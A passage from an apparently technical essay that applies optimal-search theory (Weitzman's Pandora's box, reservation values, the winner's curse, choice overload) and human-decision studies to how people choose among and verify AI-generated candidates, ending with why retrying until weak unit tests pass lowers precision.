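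Being unable to return to an earlier box matters less than one might expect. With an unlimited supply of identical boxes, Pandora never goes back, because she would already have stopped at any box worth returning to. She goes back only when the supply runs out or the remaining boxes are less promising. An earlier candidate can be lost, for example when colleagues have since rewritten the code that a patch was meant to change. Beyhaghi and Cai report that a simple threshold still guarantees at least half of the best achievable value in such cases, even if the searcher can't choose the order of inspection.

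### Which candidates deserve a check

Often an automatic score gives the checker some idea of which candidates are promising. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, ask how to reach one confirmed good candidate at the lowest total cost. Generating and scoring a candidate costs $c_{\text{gen}}$, and checking it costs $c_{\text{check}}$. A candidate with score $r$ is good with probability $h(r)$. If these probabilities are known, the best policy is to check a candidate when $h(r)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and to discard it otherwise, where $\tau$ solves

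$$c_{\text{check}}\,E[\max(h(r)-\tau,\,0)]=\tau\,c_{\text{gen}}.$$

The expected total cost is then $c_{\text{check}}/\tau$.

The threshold $\tau$ comes from comparing a check with starting afresh. Let $J$ be the expected cost of finding a good candidate from scratch. A check saves $J$ with probability $h(r)$, so it is worthwhile when $h(r)J > c_{\text{check}}$, or equivalently when $h(r) > \tau = c_{\text{check}}/J$. At the threshold the two sides are equal, which gives an equation of the same form as Weitzman's, with the cost of one more draw on one side and the expected gain from it on the other.

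Suppose generation costs 1 and checking costs 100. A tenth of the candidates score high, and half of those are good. Of the rest, only 2% are good. With a threshold between 0.02 and 0.5, only the high scorers contribute to the expected gain, so

$$100\times0.1\times(0.5-\tau)=\tau,$$

which gives $\tau=5/11$, or about 0.4545, and an expected cost of 220. That pays for 20 generated candidates and two checks. Checking everything would cost 101 per candidate with a success rate of 6.8%, or about 1,485 per good result.

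The policy deliberately discards candidates that might be good. The checker would skip even a candidate with a 40% chance of being good, because ten more generations cost only 10 and produce, on average, one with a 50% chance. The low scorers would be worth checking only if generating each candidate cost more than 240. If no more candidates can be generated, as in a fixed pool of 20, the checker should turn to the low scorers once the high scorers have failed, provided that a good result is worth more than $100/0.02=5{,}000$.

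In practice nobody knows $h(r)$ for a new task. Dughmi and colleagues' algorithm, ADAP, uses the scores only to rank candidates. It works in rounds with growing budgets. In each round it generates a batch, adds it to the pool of unchecked candidates, and checks the highest-ranked ones until one passes or the round's budget runs out. If higher scores never mean a lower chance of being good, ADAP's expected cost is at most 154 times the optimum. That guarantee is very loose, but some assumption about how scores relate to quality is unavoidable. Without one, every policy has some task on which its cost is at least $c_{\text{check}}/(4c_{\text{gen}})$ times the optimum, or 25 times in the example.

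ADAP did far better in experiments than its guarantee. The experiments compared it with the lowest-effort policy that generates and checks the same numbers of candidates for every problem and still solves them all. When a check took ten times as much effort as a generation, this fixed policy needed 2.9 times as much total effort as ADAP on competition mathematics and 5.5 times as much on programming. A fixed policy has to generate and check enough candidates to solve the hardest problem, which is more than the easy ones need. Knowing each problem's difficulty would help even more, since an idealised policy that sorted the problems into ten levels of difficulty needed about half as much effort as ADAP in mathematics.

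These savings don't carry over directly to human checkers. Each check compared a sample with a known answer or ran it through a hidden test suite, and the experiments treated the result as exact. ADAP made an average of 155 checks per mathematics problem and 61 per programming problem, and few people would read that many samples. The experiments also left out every problem for which none of the 512 samples was correct, including 33 of the 60 mathematics problems. ADAP would never have stopped on those problems, because the theory doesn't allow for giving up.

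### Not knowing the odds

A checker who doesn't know how good the candidates are likely to be has to learn this while reading them. In *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, Adam (1999) showed that a rule based on reservation values remains optimal for a large class of ways to learn, although the values change as the search goes on.

The example with 100 tasks shows how much this can matter. Only 30 of the tasks are solvable, and each candidate for those tasks has a 30% chance of being good. A good result is worth the effort of 100 inspections. Assume here that the checker makes no mistakes. The average success rate is 9%, and a checker who took that as the fixed chance for every candidate would never stop, since each inspection would seem to be worth nine times the effort. But every bad candidate makes it more likely that the task is unsolvable. After seven bad candidates,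 the chance that the task is solvable has fallen from 30% to 3.4%, and the chance that the next candidate is good is 1.02%, just above the 1% needed to justify reading it. After eight, that chance is 0.7%, and the checker should stop.

Candidates for one task also resemble each other. If six patches all edit the same function and the first fails because the bug is somewhere else, the other five have probably failed too. Weitzman warned that the best strategy could become very complicated when rewards are correlated, because opening one box then reveals something about the others. Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues (2019) confirmed this in *Pandora's Box with Correlations*, showing that no efficient method that learns from samples can come reliably close to the best strategy that adapts its order to what it finds. In *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations*, however, Gergatsouli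 and Tzamos (2023) consider the version in which the searcher wants the lowest price plus search cost, and prove that an adapted form of Weitzman's rule stays within a constant factor of the best strategy that fixes its order in advance. For the version that maximises value, Beyhaghi and Cai report that no efficient method can guarantee even this much. A checker can still make use of correlation by moving on to a candidate with a different approach after one has failed for a reason that others probably share.

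### Imperfect, partial and skipped inspections

Pandora sees exactly what is in each box, but a person who reads a proof or a business plan gets only an impression of its quality. If that impression has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the checker should discount it by half, so a candidate that looks two standard deviations better than average is probably one standard deviation better. Weak judgement is also a reason to stop sooner. With an inspection cost of 0.1, the ideal number of inspections drops from 5.5 to 3.2, and the value of the search drops from 0.90 to 0.25.

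Mistakes in applying the stopping rule also do harm. *Cognitive Models of Optimal Sequential Search with Recall* (Bhatia, He and colleagues, 2021) considers a searcher who opens boxes holding 100 to 999 points and means to stop only at 900 or more, but makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. Eight boxes in nine fall below 900, so at each box the searcher has a 22% chance of stopping wrongly and an 8% chance of stopping rightly. This searcher ends up with about 620 points on average. (The paper gives 500, but that is the average for the wrong stops alone.) Similarly, when a checker takes the first candidate that passes, each bad candidate checked adds to the chance of a false acceptance.

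Inspection can also come in stages. A checker might skim a candidate for a minute before deciding whether to spend an hour on it, much as the initial graders of the Erdős answers passed a few on to experts. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, Weitzman's rule still applies. Each candidate has a reservation value at its current stage, and the checker always continues with the candidate whose value is highest, even if that means leaving another half-read.

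The rule no longer holds if a candidate can be accepted without inspection. Suppose there is a single candidate, with no alternative available, that is worth 100 if good and does 20 of harm if bad. A perfect inspection that costs 1 is worthwhile only if the chance that the candidate is bad exceeds 5%. If a bad candidate did 1,000 of harm, that threshold would drop to 0.1%. As models improve, more candidates in low-stakes work will be too unlikely to be bad to justify inspection.

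Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, showed that with several candidates, the option to take one without inspecting it can change both the order of inspection and the moment to stop. Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, proved that finding the exact best policy is NP-hard, so no known method does this quickly for large pools, though efficient methods can get as close to the best policy as one likes. Simpler plans also do well. Beyhaghi and Cai report that a searcher who decides in advance which candidates must be inspected before they can be taken can always get at least 80% of the best achievable value.

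Weitzman's rule can also fail when the result depends on more than the best candidate. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (Olszewski and Weber, 2015) gives the example of a student who tries out courses before choosing a major and benefits from all of them. For most payoffs of this kind, no simple extension of the rule is optimal for every set of costs and odds. In software, two partial fixes together solved the Django bug, and a checker who looked only for the best single patch would have thrown them away.

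### Do people stop too early or too late?

Bhatia and colleagues gave people a problem almost identical to Weitzman's. In each round, participants saw 35 closed boxes and knew that each held between 100 and 999 gems, with every number equally likely. Opening a box cost between 1 and 50 gems depending on the round, and they could return to any box they had opened. One group saw the contents as a number and the other as a picture of a pile of gems.

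Both groups stopped much too early. The ideal searcher would have opened 10.3 boxes on average, but the two groups opened 3.9 and 3.4. They settled for less than the ideal threshold in 53% and 60% of rounds, and searched for too long in only 3% and 2%. They still earned only about 10% less than the ideal searcher, because the first few boxes bring most of the gain.

People did seem to use thresholds, as 86% of rounds ended with a participant taking the box they had just opened, but their thresholds were lower than ideal. Bhatia and colleagues found that a mixture of risk aversion, the mental effort of searching and random error best explained the behaviour. If that effort is a real burden to the person, some of this early stopping isn't a mistake.

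van de Wouw, McKay and Furl (2024), in *Biased expectations about future choice options predict sequential economic decisions*, studied searches with no way back, in which people chose among phone contracts that appeared one at a time. Participants again tended to stop too early, and the gap grew when the ideal searcher would have looked for longer. The best explanation for many of them was pessimism: they expected later offers to be worse than they were. A checker who thinks poorly of AI output might skip good candidates in the same way, though nobody in this experiment was checking AI output.

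People often stop searching too early, but van de Wouw and colleagues mention other experiments in which people searched for too long. The review *Active information sampling in health and disease* also finds both errors, depending on the task. Practice seems to help. In *Learning When to Stop Searching*, people who searched repeatedly from the same distributions came close to ideal stopping. Someone who reviews patches from the same coding agent every day has a similar chance to learn, but only if they sometimes keep reading after finding an acceptable patch, so that they see what they would have missed.

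### Search fatigue

Weitzman's inspection costs do not depend on how many boxes Pandora has opened. In *Search Gaps and Consumer Fatigue*, Ursu, Zhang and Honka (2023) model costs that rise with each option inspected and return to a baseline after a break. They fitted the model to records of online shopping, in which shoppers often paused and resumed later. They estimated that fatigue had a larger effect than the baseline cost of searching, and UCLA Anderson Review puts that effect at ten times the time and mental effort of visiting one more site.

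A searcher should lower their standard as inspection costs rise. In the normal example, if fatigue raises the cost of an inspection from 0.01 to 0.1, the reservation value falls from 1.94 to 0.90. A tired checker may then be right to accept a candidate they would have rejected an hour earlier, but should first look back through the earlier candidates for a better one. Taking a break can be better than accepting the current candidate or going back to an earlier one. Fatigue can also make inspection less accurate, which these models leave out.

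In the model of *Search Fatigue, Choice Deferral, and Closure*, people whose search is interrupted are more likely to put off the choice when they can resume soon and when interruptions are rare. A reviewer who can return to a queue of AI-written patches at any time might therefore leave more of them undecided.

### When more alternatives lead to no choice

In experiments, shoppers offered more flavours of jam were less likely to buy any. This seems to contradict the result that a larger pool never leaves an ideal searcher worse off. Kuksov and Villas-Boas show that a larger selection can make even perfectly rational shoppers less likely to buy, provided that the alternatives aren't independent.

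In the model, a buyer's taste is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and a firm spaces its $n$ products evenly along the line. The buyer loses $t$ times the distance between the product they choose and their ideal. They know $n$ but not where each product lies, and finding out costs $c$ per product. They can evaluate products one by one, pick one at random or buy nothing.

With a single product in the middle, nobody needs to search and the average loss is $0.25t$. If each evaluation costs $0.05t$, the average loss including search falls to $0.17t$ with two products and $0.16t$ with three, but returns to $0.25t$ with an unlimited number. Buyers leave with nothing when this loss exceeds what their ideal product would be worth to them, so the share who buy is highest at some finite number of products. That number falls as the cost of evaluation rises. One product is better than two or three when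 each evaluation costs more than about $0.15t$. Buyers with unusual tastes prefer a larger range than those near the middle, who would most like a single product made for them.

A larger range hurts here because the firm spreads the whole set out again instead of adding new products to the old ones, so the compromise product in the middle becomes one of many. The buyer also learns less from each evaluation, since rejecting one of two products reveals exactly what the other is, while rejecting one of a hundred reveals almost nothing about the rest.

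A design tool that deliberately spreads its proposals over many styles behaves like this, but independent answers from one model to one prompt don't. Three contrasting designs from such a tool may serve a user better than fifty, unless the tool labels them by style. With labels, a user who wants something plain can skip the ornate designs without opening them.

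## Picking the best of several candidates with imperfect judgement

Weitzman's searcher knows exactly what each opened box is worth, but a person comparing AI-written candidates has only an impression of each and may prefer a worse one. How much having more candidates helps depends on how closely these impressions match the candidates' true worth.

Suppose that each candidate has a true worth $X$ and that the checker gives it a score

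$$S=X+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an error, or *noise*, that has nothing to do with the candidate's worth. Measure worth in standard deviations, with the average candidate at zero, and let $v$ be the variance of the noise. If worth and noise are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and worth is $\rho=1/\sqrt{1+v}$. A checker who scores n independent candidates from the same source and keeps the highest scorer can expect a pick worth

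$$\rho E_n,$$

where $E_n$ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

The formula takes two steps to derive. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+v}$, so the highest of n scores averages $E_n\sqrt{1+v}$. Differences in worth produce only a share $1/(1+v)$ of the variance in the scores, and noise produces the rest, so candidates with a given score have an average worth of that score divided by $1+v$. Dividing the average top score by $1+v$ gives the average worth of the top-scoring candidate, $E_n/\sqrt{1+v}$, which is $\rho E_n$.

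| Correlation between score and worth | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect judgement) | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 1.41 | 2.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The first few candidates bring most of the gain. Going from one candidate to four adds more than going from 16 to 100, whatever the quality of the judgement. Better judgement raises the gain proportionally for any number of candidates. A checker with a correlation of 0.5 needs about 31 candidates to do as well as a perfect judge with four.

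*Artificial Intelligence Clones* (2025) models an extreme case of this trade-off, in which a person looking for a compatible match can either meet two people or have an AI system search 10,000, judging each less accurately than a meeting would. The AI search finds the closer match if compatibility depends on ten traits or fewer, but meeting two people works better if it depends on 150 or more. As a rough guide, in the normal model the better of two perfectly judged candidates is worth 0.56 and the apparent best of 10,000 is worth $3.85\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the AI's judgements and true worth. The larger search therefore does worse only if $\rho$ is below about 0.15.

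### Why the winner looks better than it is

The top-scoring candidate usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the checker overrated it. Its score therefore overstates its worth on average, even if the checker's errors average out to zero across the whole pool. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win and overpay.

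Suppose the true worth of AI-generated website designs has a standard deviation of $1,000, and the checker's errors have the same standard deviation. Of two designs, the one the checker rates higher will on average seem to be worth about $800 more than an average design, but will really be worth about $400 more. With 16 designs, the winner will seem to be worth about $2,500 more but will really be worth about $1,250 more. The overstatement grows with the number of designs because a larger pool gives more chances for a large error in a design's favour.

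In this example the checker should halve the apparent advantage of any candidate, however many there are. The general multiplier is $\rho^2$ when the score is in the same units as worth. (It is $\rho$ when the score is in its own standard deviations, as in the earlier example of a checker whose impressions have a correlation of 0.5 with quality.)

Shrinking every score by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged, so the top scorer is still the right pick despite the winner's curse. The curse matters when the checker compares the pick with something outside the pool. If a human designer could produce a design worth $2,000 more than the average AI design at no extra cost, the top-scoring of 16 AI designs would appear to beat it by $500 but would actually fall short by $750. A fresh assessment by someone who didn't help pick the winner would correct this, because the new errors are as likely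 to understate its value as to overstate it.

### When extra candidates cannot hurt

More candidates can't lower the expected worth of the pick if three conditions hold: the checker judges each candidate as accurately in a large set as in a small one, all the candidates come from the same source, and a higher score always means a higher expected worth. The checker replaces the current leader only when a new candidate scores higher and therefore has a higher expected worth. Some of these switches will be mistakes, but on average they improve the pick. This reasoning applies to every added candidate and doesn't require normal distributions.

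The condition about scores can fail when a candidate has been optimised to look good, and the condition about sources can fail when someone adds candidates from a weaker model. Suppose a checker has one patch from a strong coding agent, worth 1, and someone adds a patch from a weak agent, worth 0. If the checker's errors have a standard deviation of 2, the weak patch will get the higher score 36% of the time, and the expected worth of the pick will drop from 1 to 0.64. A checker who knew which agent wrote each patch could avoid this loss by marking down the weaker agent's work.

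The same contrast appears when candidates are simply good or bad. Take a checker with a sensitivity $d'$ of 1, meaning that the average good candidate looks one standard deviation better than the average bad one. If a pool holds exactly one good candidate and $n-1$ bad ones, the checker picks the good one with probability

$$\int \varphi(x-d')\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi(x-d')$ is the probability density of the good candidate's score at $x$, and $\Phi(x)^{n-1}$ is the chance that all the bad ones score lower. The table compares this pool with one in which every candidate independently has a 25% chance of being good.

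| n | Chance of a good pick, one good and the rest bad | Chance of a good pick, each good with probability 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% |
| 2 | 76% | 35% |
| 4 | 55% | 45% |
| 16 | 26% | 64% |

The checker's ability is the same throughout. Every candidate added in the middle column is a distraction, while a candidate added in the last column may be another good one.

This helps explain two seemingly conflicting results about language models as pickers. Zhao and colleagues found that a model chose more accurately from larger pools of its own solutions, but those pools also tended to contain more correct solutions. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models from four open-weight families between 5 and 160 options, exactly one of them correct, in tasks that included medical diagnosis and scientific classification. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of options rose. With only one correct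 option, we would expect some decline even if a model considered the last option as carefully as the first.

### Dividing a fixed amount of time

People rarely have unlimited time, so a larger set often means less attention for each candidate. Suppose the checker divides a fixed amount of time equally among n candidates. If each minute of reading gives an independent piece of evidence, halving the time doubles the variance of the noise. Let that variance be 0.1 when the checker spends all the time on one candidate, compared with a variance of 1 in true worth. With n candidates it is $0.1n$, and the expected worth of the pick becomes

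$$\frac{E_n}{\sqrt{1+0.1n}}.$$

This rises from 0 with one candidate to 0.87 with four, peaks at about 1.10 with 13 and falls to 0.76 with 100. Spending one minute on each of 100 candidates works about as well as spending the same 100 minutes on only three. The numerator grows slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, while the denominator grows roughly as the square root of n, so with a vast number of candidates the pick would be little better than a random one.

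The peak is fairly flat, since any number of candidates from 6 to 30 gives an expected worth of at least 1.0. The best number rises with the time available, from about six for a checker with a tenth as much time to about 50 for one with ten times as much. The noise variance of 0.1 is only an assumption, and real reading may not produce evidence at a steady rate. If it takes ten minutes to understand even the outline of a proof, spending one minute on each of 100 proofs would be almost useless. Extra reading also won't reduce an error that comes from a misconception.

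### Skimming first and reading closely later

The fall after 13 candidates comes from giving every candidate the same attention. The checker could discard 87 of the 100 without reading them and get back to 1.10, much as an ideal searcher can ignore additions to the pool.

A quick first pass does better than discarding at random. Suppose the checker spends half the time skimming all the candidates and the other half on the five that look best, then combines the evidence from both readings. With 100 candidates and 100 minutes, that means 30 seconds on each candidate, then ten minutes on each finalist. The table gives the approximate expected worth of the pick.

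| n | Equal time for every candidate | Skim all, then read the best five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 13 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 30 | 1.02 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.02 |

With 100 candidates, the skim's scores have a correlation of only 0.22 with true worth. Even so, the five finalists are on average 0.44 standard deviations better than the pool, and the checker can then compare them carefully. The best n rises from about 13 to about 30, and the value declines much more slowly beyond that. It still declines, because a skim spread over 1,000 candidates selects finalists that are hardly better than random ones.

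The calculation assumes that skimming is just a less accurate form of reading. If a checker who skims mostly notices neat formatting or confident prose, and neither is related to quality, they will have spent half the time choosing finalists that are no better than average.

### Letting an AI narrow the choice

An AI system can instead narrow down the candidates before a person chooses. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people who sorted images into 16 categories such as animals and vehicles. For each image, an AI classifier estimated how likely each category was, and the person had to choose from the categories that passed a cutoff, called the *prediction set*. A stricter cutoff gives shorter sets but leaves out the right answer more often.

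The participants made 194,407 choices, covering every set that the system could produce for 1,200 images. When the set contained the right answer, people were more accurate with smaller sets, except on very easy images. This resembles the middle column of the table with one good candidate, because a larger set added only wrong answers. The result therefore doesn't show whether people also paid less attention to each option in larger sets.

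On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the classifier. In a lenient version of the experiment, people could choose "Other" and give a category outside the set. They did worse with this option than without it at every cutoff in the useful range. Code reviewers may still need the option to reject every patch, because all the patches for a bug may be wrong, whereas each image in the experiment had a right answer among the 16 categories.

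Narrowing the candidates does harm when it removes a right answer that the person would have chosen. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines harm as a case in which someone would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. If the system leaves out the right answer in 5% of cases, and people would have got 60% of those right alone, it does harm in 3% of all cases, assuming that removing wrong answers never causes a mistake. The people harmed may not be the people helped, so higher average accuracy can hide serious losses in medicine or law. In data from two experiments, the paper finds a trade-off between average accuracy and this kind of harm.

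*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to a game in which each choice affects the next. Players tried to contain a wildfire on a grid of 100 tiles by extinguishing one burning tile at a time. An AI agent scored every burning tile, and the system let players choose only from tiles with scores close to the best. The 1,600 participants played 16,000 games, with different limits on how far a tile's score could fall below the best.

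Players' reward fell with every tile that caught fire. With the best limit, their average reward was 29.65% better than when they played without help and 2.31% better than the AI agent's. One plausible explanation is that the system blocked the players' worst mistakes but let them use their own judgement where the agent rated the tiles about equally. The 2.31% may be slightly too high, because it comes from the best of dozens of limits and is itself subject to the winner's curse. The game was also simple, and the players weren't firefighters.

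Removing almost all choice can make the work worse for the person doing it. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as strong winds or a low battery. The screen always listed six actions, but each group could select either one, two, four or all six, always including the right one.

People with only one option made better decisions because that option was always right. But they felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than people with more options, and these differences grew over the ten emergencies. Among those with at least two options, people who felt more autonomous also decided more accurately, though that correlation doesn't show that autonomy caused the accuracy. A reviewer who only confirms an AI system's single choice might gradually lose interest in checking it, which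 would matter most when the system was wrong.

### More advice, more options and middling picks

Extra AI output can also provide more opinions about the same options. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked people to make 50 yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a first guess, read advice from a panel of one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was a simple prediction rule that was right 70% of the time and came with a written explanation of its reasoning. The study had 348 participants, 260 of whom took part in the comparison of panel sizes.

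In the income task, people who consulted three AIs were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those who consulted one. Consulting three AIs also helped people predict whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Median accuracy was 68% with three AIs and 64% with one. For predictions of reoffending, consulting three AIs instead of one made no significant difference. Consulting five brought no further improvement in any task.

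If the AIs had made independent errors, a majority vote would have been right 78% of the time with three and 84% with five. But the actual AIs had learned from the same data and probably shared many mistakes, so the fourth and fifth may have added little. Reading the five AIs' advice significantly improved people's accuracy in every task when the AIs split four to one, but in none when they split three to two.

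Agreement among AIs could also mislead people. In the income task with three AIs, people whose first answer was right kept it 60% of the time when two of the AIs disagreed with them, but only 21% of the time when all three did. A checker who sees the same change in several patches may also be inclined to trust it, but if one model wrote all the patches, they may all repeat the same mistake.

None of these experiments varied the number of AI-written texts, patches or designs that people chose among. The closest large body of evidence is on *choice overload*, the idea that too many options make people less satisfied with their choice, more likely to regret it or less likely to choose at all. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined 50 experiments in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010) and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between experiments. In *Choice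 Overload* (2015), Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman combined 99 results and found that larger sets were more likely to cause overload when the options were complex, the task was difficult or people were unsure of their preferences. The effect also depended on what people were trying to achieve.

These conclusions are compatible, since the average effect can be near zero if more options helped in some experiments and hurt in others. Comparing long technical patches under a deadline has several of the features that Chernev and colleagues associate with overload. But most of this research measures satisfaction, regret or willingness to buy, so it provides little evidence about whether people find the best option.

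A varied set can also influence which option people prefer. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, showed 50 people grids of eight posters and asked which they liked most. Despite the title, the researchers made the posters by hand to control how much the designs varied, from sparse to crowded. People chose one of the two posters in the middle of the range 56% of the time in varied grids and 34% of the time in grids of similar posters. Random choice would give 25%.

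Chen and Jiao suggest that people form an impression of the average design and are drawn towards it. But the comparison between the two kinds of grid is weak. The similar grids contained four posters from the middle of the range, but the count included only two of them, so the other two could have taken choices from the two that were counted. People may also just like moderately busy posters. Participants didn't rate each poster on its own, which would have helped separate these explanations. If the pull towards the middle is real, a designer who asks an AI tool for bolder variations may still choose a conventional one.

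### Picking without having to say yes

If a checker becomes more suspicious and marks every candidate down by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, so the checker still picks the same one. But a checker who has to accept or reject candidates may now reject a good one they would have accepted before.

In visual search experiments, people looking for a target among similar objects miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* (Taylor, Hilchey and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments, with 41, 40 and 44 adults, that changed only the question. There was a strong low-prevalence effect when people were asked whether a target was present, but no detectable effect when they were asked to identify the item that most resembled the target, whether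 or not a target was present.

Gillies and Kosovicheva (2025), in *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*, added a yes-or-no question because real searches often end with one. People looked for a T among shapes that were nearly Ts, clicked on the most T-like one and then said whether it was a true T. When true Ts were rare, people who had clicked on one were less likely to say it was real. Similarly, in videos of road traffic, people found the most hazardous place in the scene equally well whether hazards were common or rare, but they were less likely to say that a driver would need to respond when hazards were rare.

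The problem in the road experiment therefore arose after people had found the hazard. Similarly, a reviewer might correctly identify the best of five patches and then reject it because most patches they see are bad. Asking reviewers to rank the patches before accepting or rejecting any would at least record which one looked best, so a colleague could review it too.

Stopping once an item has been picked isn't a solution either. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) point out that a forced pick selects something even when there is no target, which is most of the time in a low-prevalence search. An airport using this method, for example, would flag an item in every bag.

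The yes-or-no decision also has to allow for the winner's curse, since the best-looking patch in a pool of bad ones can look quite good. The checker can reduce both problems by using different evidence for each step, for example by picking a patch through a quick comparison and then accepting or rejecting it using a test that wasn't part of that comparison. The luck that made the patch look best won't affect the test result, which is also more reliable evidence than the checker's memory of how many earlier patches were bad.

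## Accepting the first candidate that passes

Many pipelines check one candidate at a time instead of comparing several. The AI system generates a candidate, the checker accepts or rejects it, and the system tries again after each rejection until the checker accepts one or gives up. A coding agent that retries until its patch passes the tests works this way, and so does a developer who keeps asking for a new version until one looks right. The method saves reading because the checker stops at the first acceptance. Retrying doesn't make the check any more reliable, though the method seems safe because every accepted candidate has passed a check.

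### Precision does not depend on the number of attempts

Take a single task and suppose that each candidate is good with probability $p$, independently of the others. On any attempt, the checker accepts a good candidate with probability $tp$ and a bad one with probability $f(1-p)$. Let $s$ be the sum of the two, which is the chance that an attempt ends in an acceptance. The checker reaches attempt $k$ only after $k-1$ rejections, which has probability $(1-s)^{k-1}$. Adding up the first n attempts gives

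$$P(\text{good acceptance})=\frac{tp}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^n\right],$$

$$P(\text{bad acceptance})=\frac{f(1-p)}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^n\right].$$

Both expressions contain the same bracketed factor, so n cancels when we calculate the share of accepted candidates that are good. That share is the usual formula for precision, $tp/[tp+f(1-p)]$.

More attempts raise only the bracket, which is the chance of accepting any candidate. Suppose $p=0.01$, $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$. The checker accepts a candidate 11% of the time with one attempt, 68% with ten and 99.7% with fifty, but in each case the accepted candidate is bad 11 times out of 12.

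The same formulas apply if the AI generates, say, fifty candidates in one batch and the checker goes through them in random order, accepting the first that passes.

### The break-even rule

Let $B$ be the benefit of accepting a good candidate and $L$ the loss from accepting a bad one. An acceptance is worth $B$ times the precision minus $L$ times the rest, which is positive only if

$$\text{precision}>\frac{L}{B+L}.$$

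If a bad acceptance does as much harm as a good one does good, precision must exceed 50%. If it does four times as much harm, precision must exceed 80%. For a checker with $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, more than 10% of the candidates must be good in the first case and more than about 31% in the second.

For a single task with a known $p$, the checker should continue until a candidate passes if precision is above the threshold, and otherwise should never start. When each inspection costs $c$, another attempt is worthwhile only if $tpB-f(1-p)L>c$.

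### Easy and hard tasks together

In practice, people set one limit on attempts for many tasks without knowing which are hard. Suppose $p$ is 0.5 for half the tasks and 0.01 for the other half. The checker again has $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$. A good acceptance adds 1 and a bad one subtracts 1. Generating and checking subtract nothing, unlike in the earlier example with 100 tasks, so only bad acceptances can lower the total.

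| Maximum attempts per task | Tasks with a good acceptance | Tasks with a bad acceptance | Precision | Hard tasks' share of acceptances on the last attempt | Net value per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0% | 7.5% | 75% | 18% | 0.155 |
| 3 | 40.6% | 17.7% | 70% | 41% | 0.229 |
| 10 | 47.8% | 36.2% | 57% | 98% | 0.116 |
| 50 | 49.2% | 50.7% | 49% | 100% | −0.015 |

Precision stays at 90% for the easy tasks and 8% for the hard ones, but overall precision falls as more of the new acceptances come from the hard tasks. Net value peaks at three attempts and becomes negative at the 29th.

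The break-even rule applies here to the acceptances that one more attempt would add. On the fourth attempt, only 45% of the new acceptances are good, below the required 50%. A team that looked only at overall precision could easily miss this, because precision is still 57% after ten attempts, even though the last seven have halved the net value.

The best limit is five attempts if $L$ is 0.5, two if $L$ is 2, and one if $L$ is 3. If $L$ is above about 3.1, even one attempt loses value on average.

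### Unit tests that miss bugs

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first made this argument about AI systems that retry until they pass a test. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises in which each exercise comes with a few unit tests. Other researchers had since written much more thorough tests for the same exercises. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests to accept or reject AI-written programs, then used the thorough tests to check which accepted programs were correct.

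One exercise was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote one that also cut off the numbers' decimals, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

With unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy on a task can't exceed its precision. Weaker models had lower precision, and for many of them it was below the first-try accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study. Those models could never match that accuracy by retrying, however cheap their attempts were.

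Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted between 0 and 8 for each wrong one that passed. They treated computing as free. The best number of attempts was often below ten, and with a penalty of 4 it was at most five for all four models they plotted. With a high enough penalty it was zero. But at low penalties, some models kept gaining from many more attempts because their precision fell more slowly. They found no clear reason for this difference.

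They attribute the low numbers to the same mixture of easy and hard tasks. For one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, they estimated that 58% of exercises were easy and the rest hard, and that 87% of its programs were correct on the easy ones and 13% on the hard ones. The tests passed every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so precision is 96% on easy exercises and 37% on hard ones. By the break-even rule, retrying on hard exercises does harm once the penalty exceeds 0.6. The best limit is three attempts with a penalty of 0.7, two with a penalty of 1 and one with a penalty of 2.

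Current models solve exercises like these easily, but the same arithmetic applies to tasks that are still hard for them. How much precision falls depends on the quality of the tests. Much of the gap between weak and strong models came from exercises with poor tests, which made up 70 of 150 in one set and 128 of 321 in the other. A few of the programs counted as wrong were also debatable, such as one that reports an error when given an empty list, where the thorough tests expect an empty list back.

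### Setting a higher passing score

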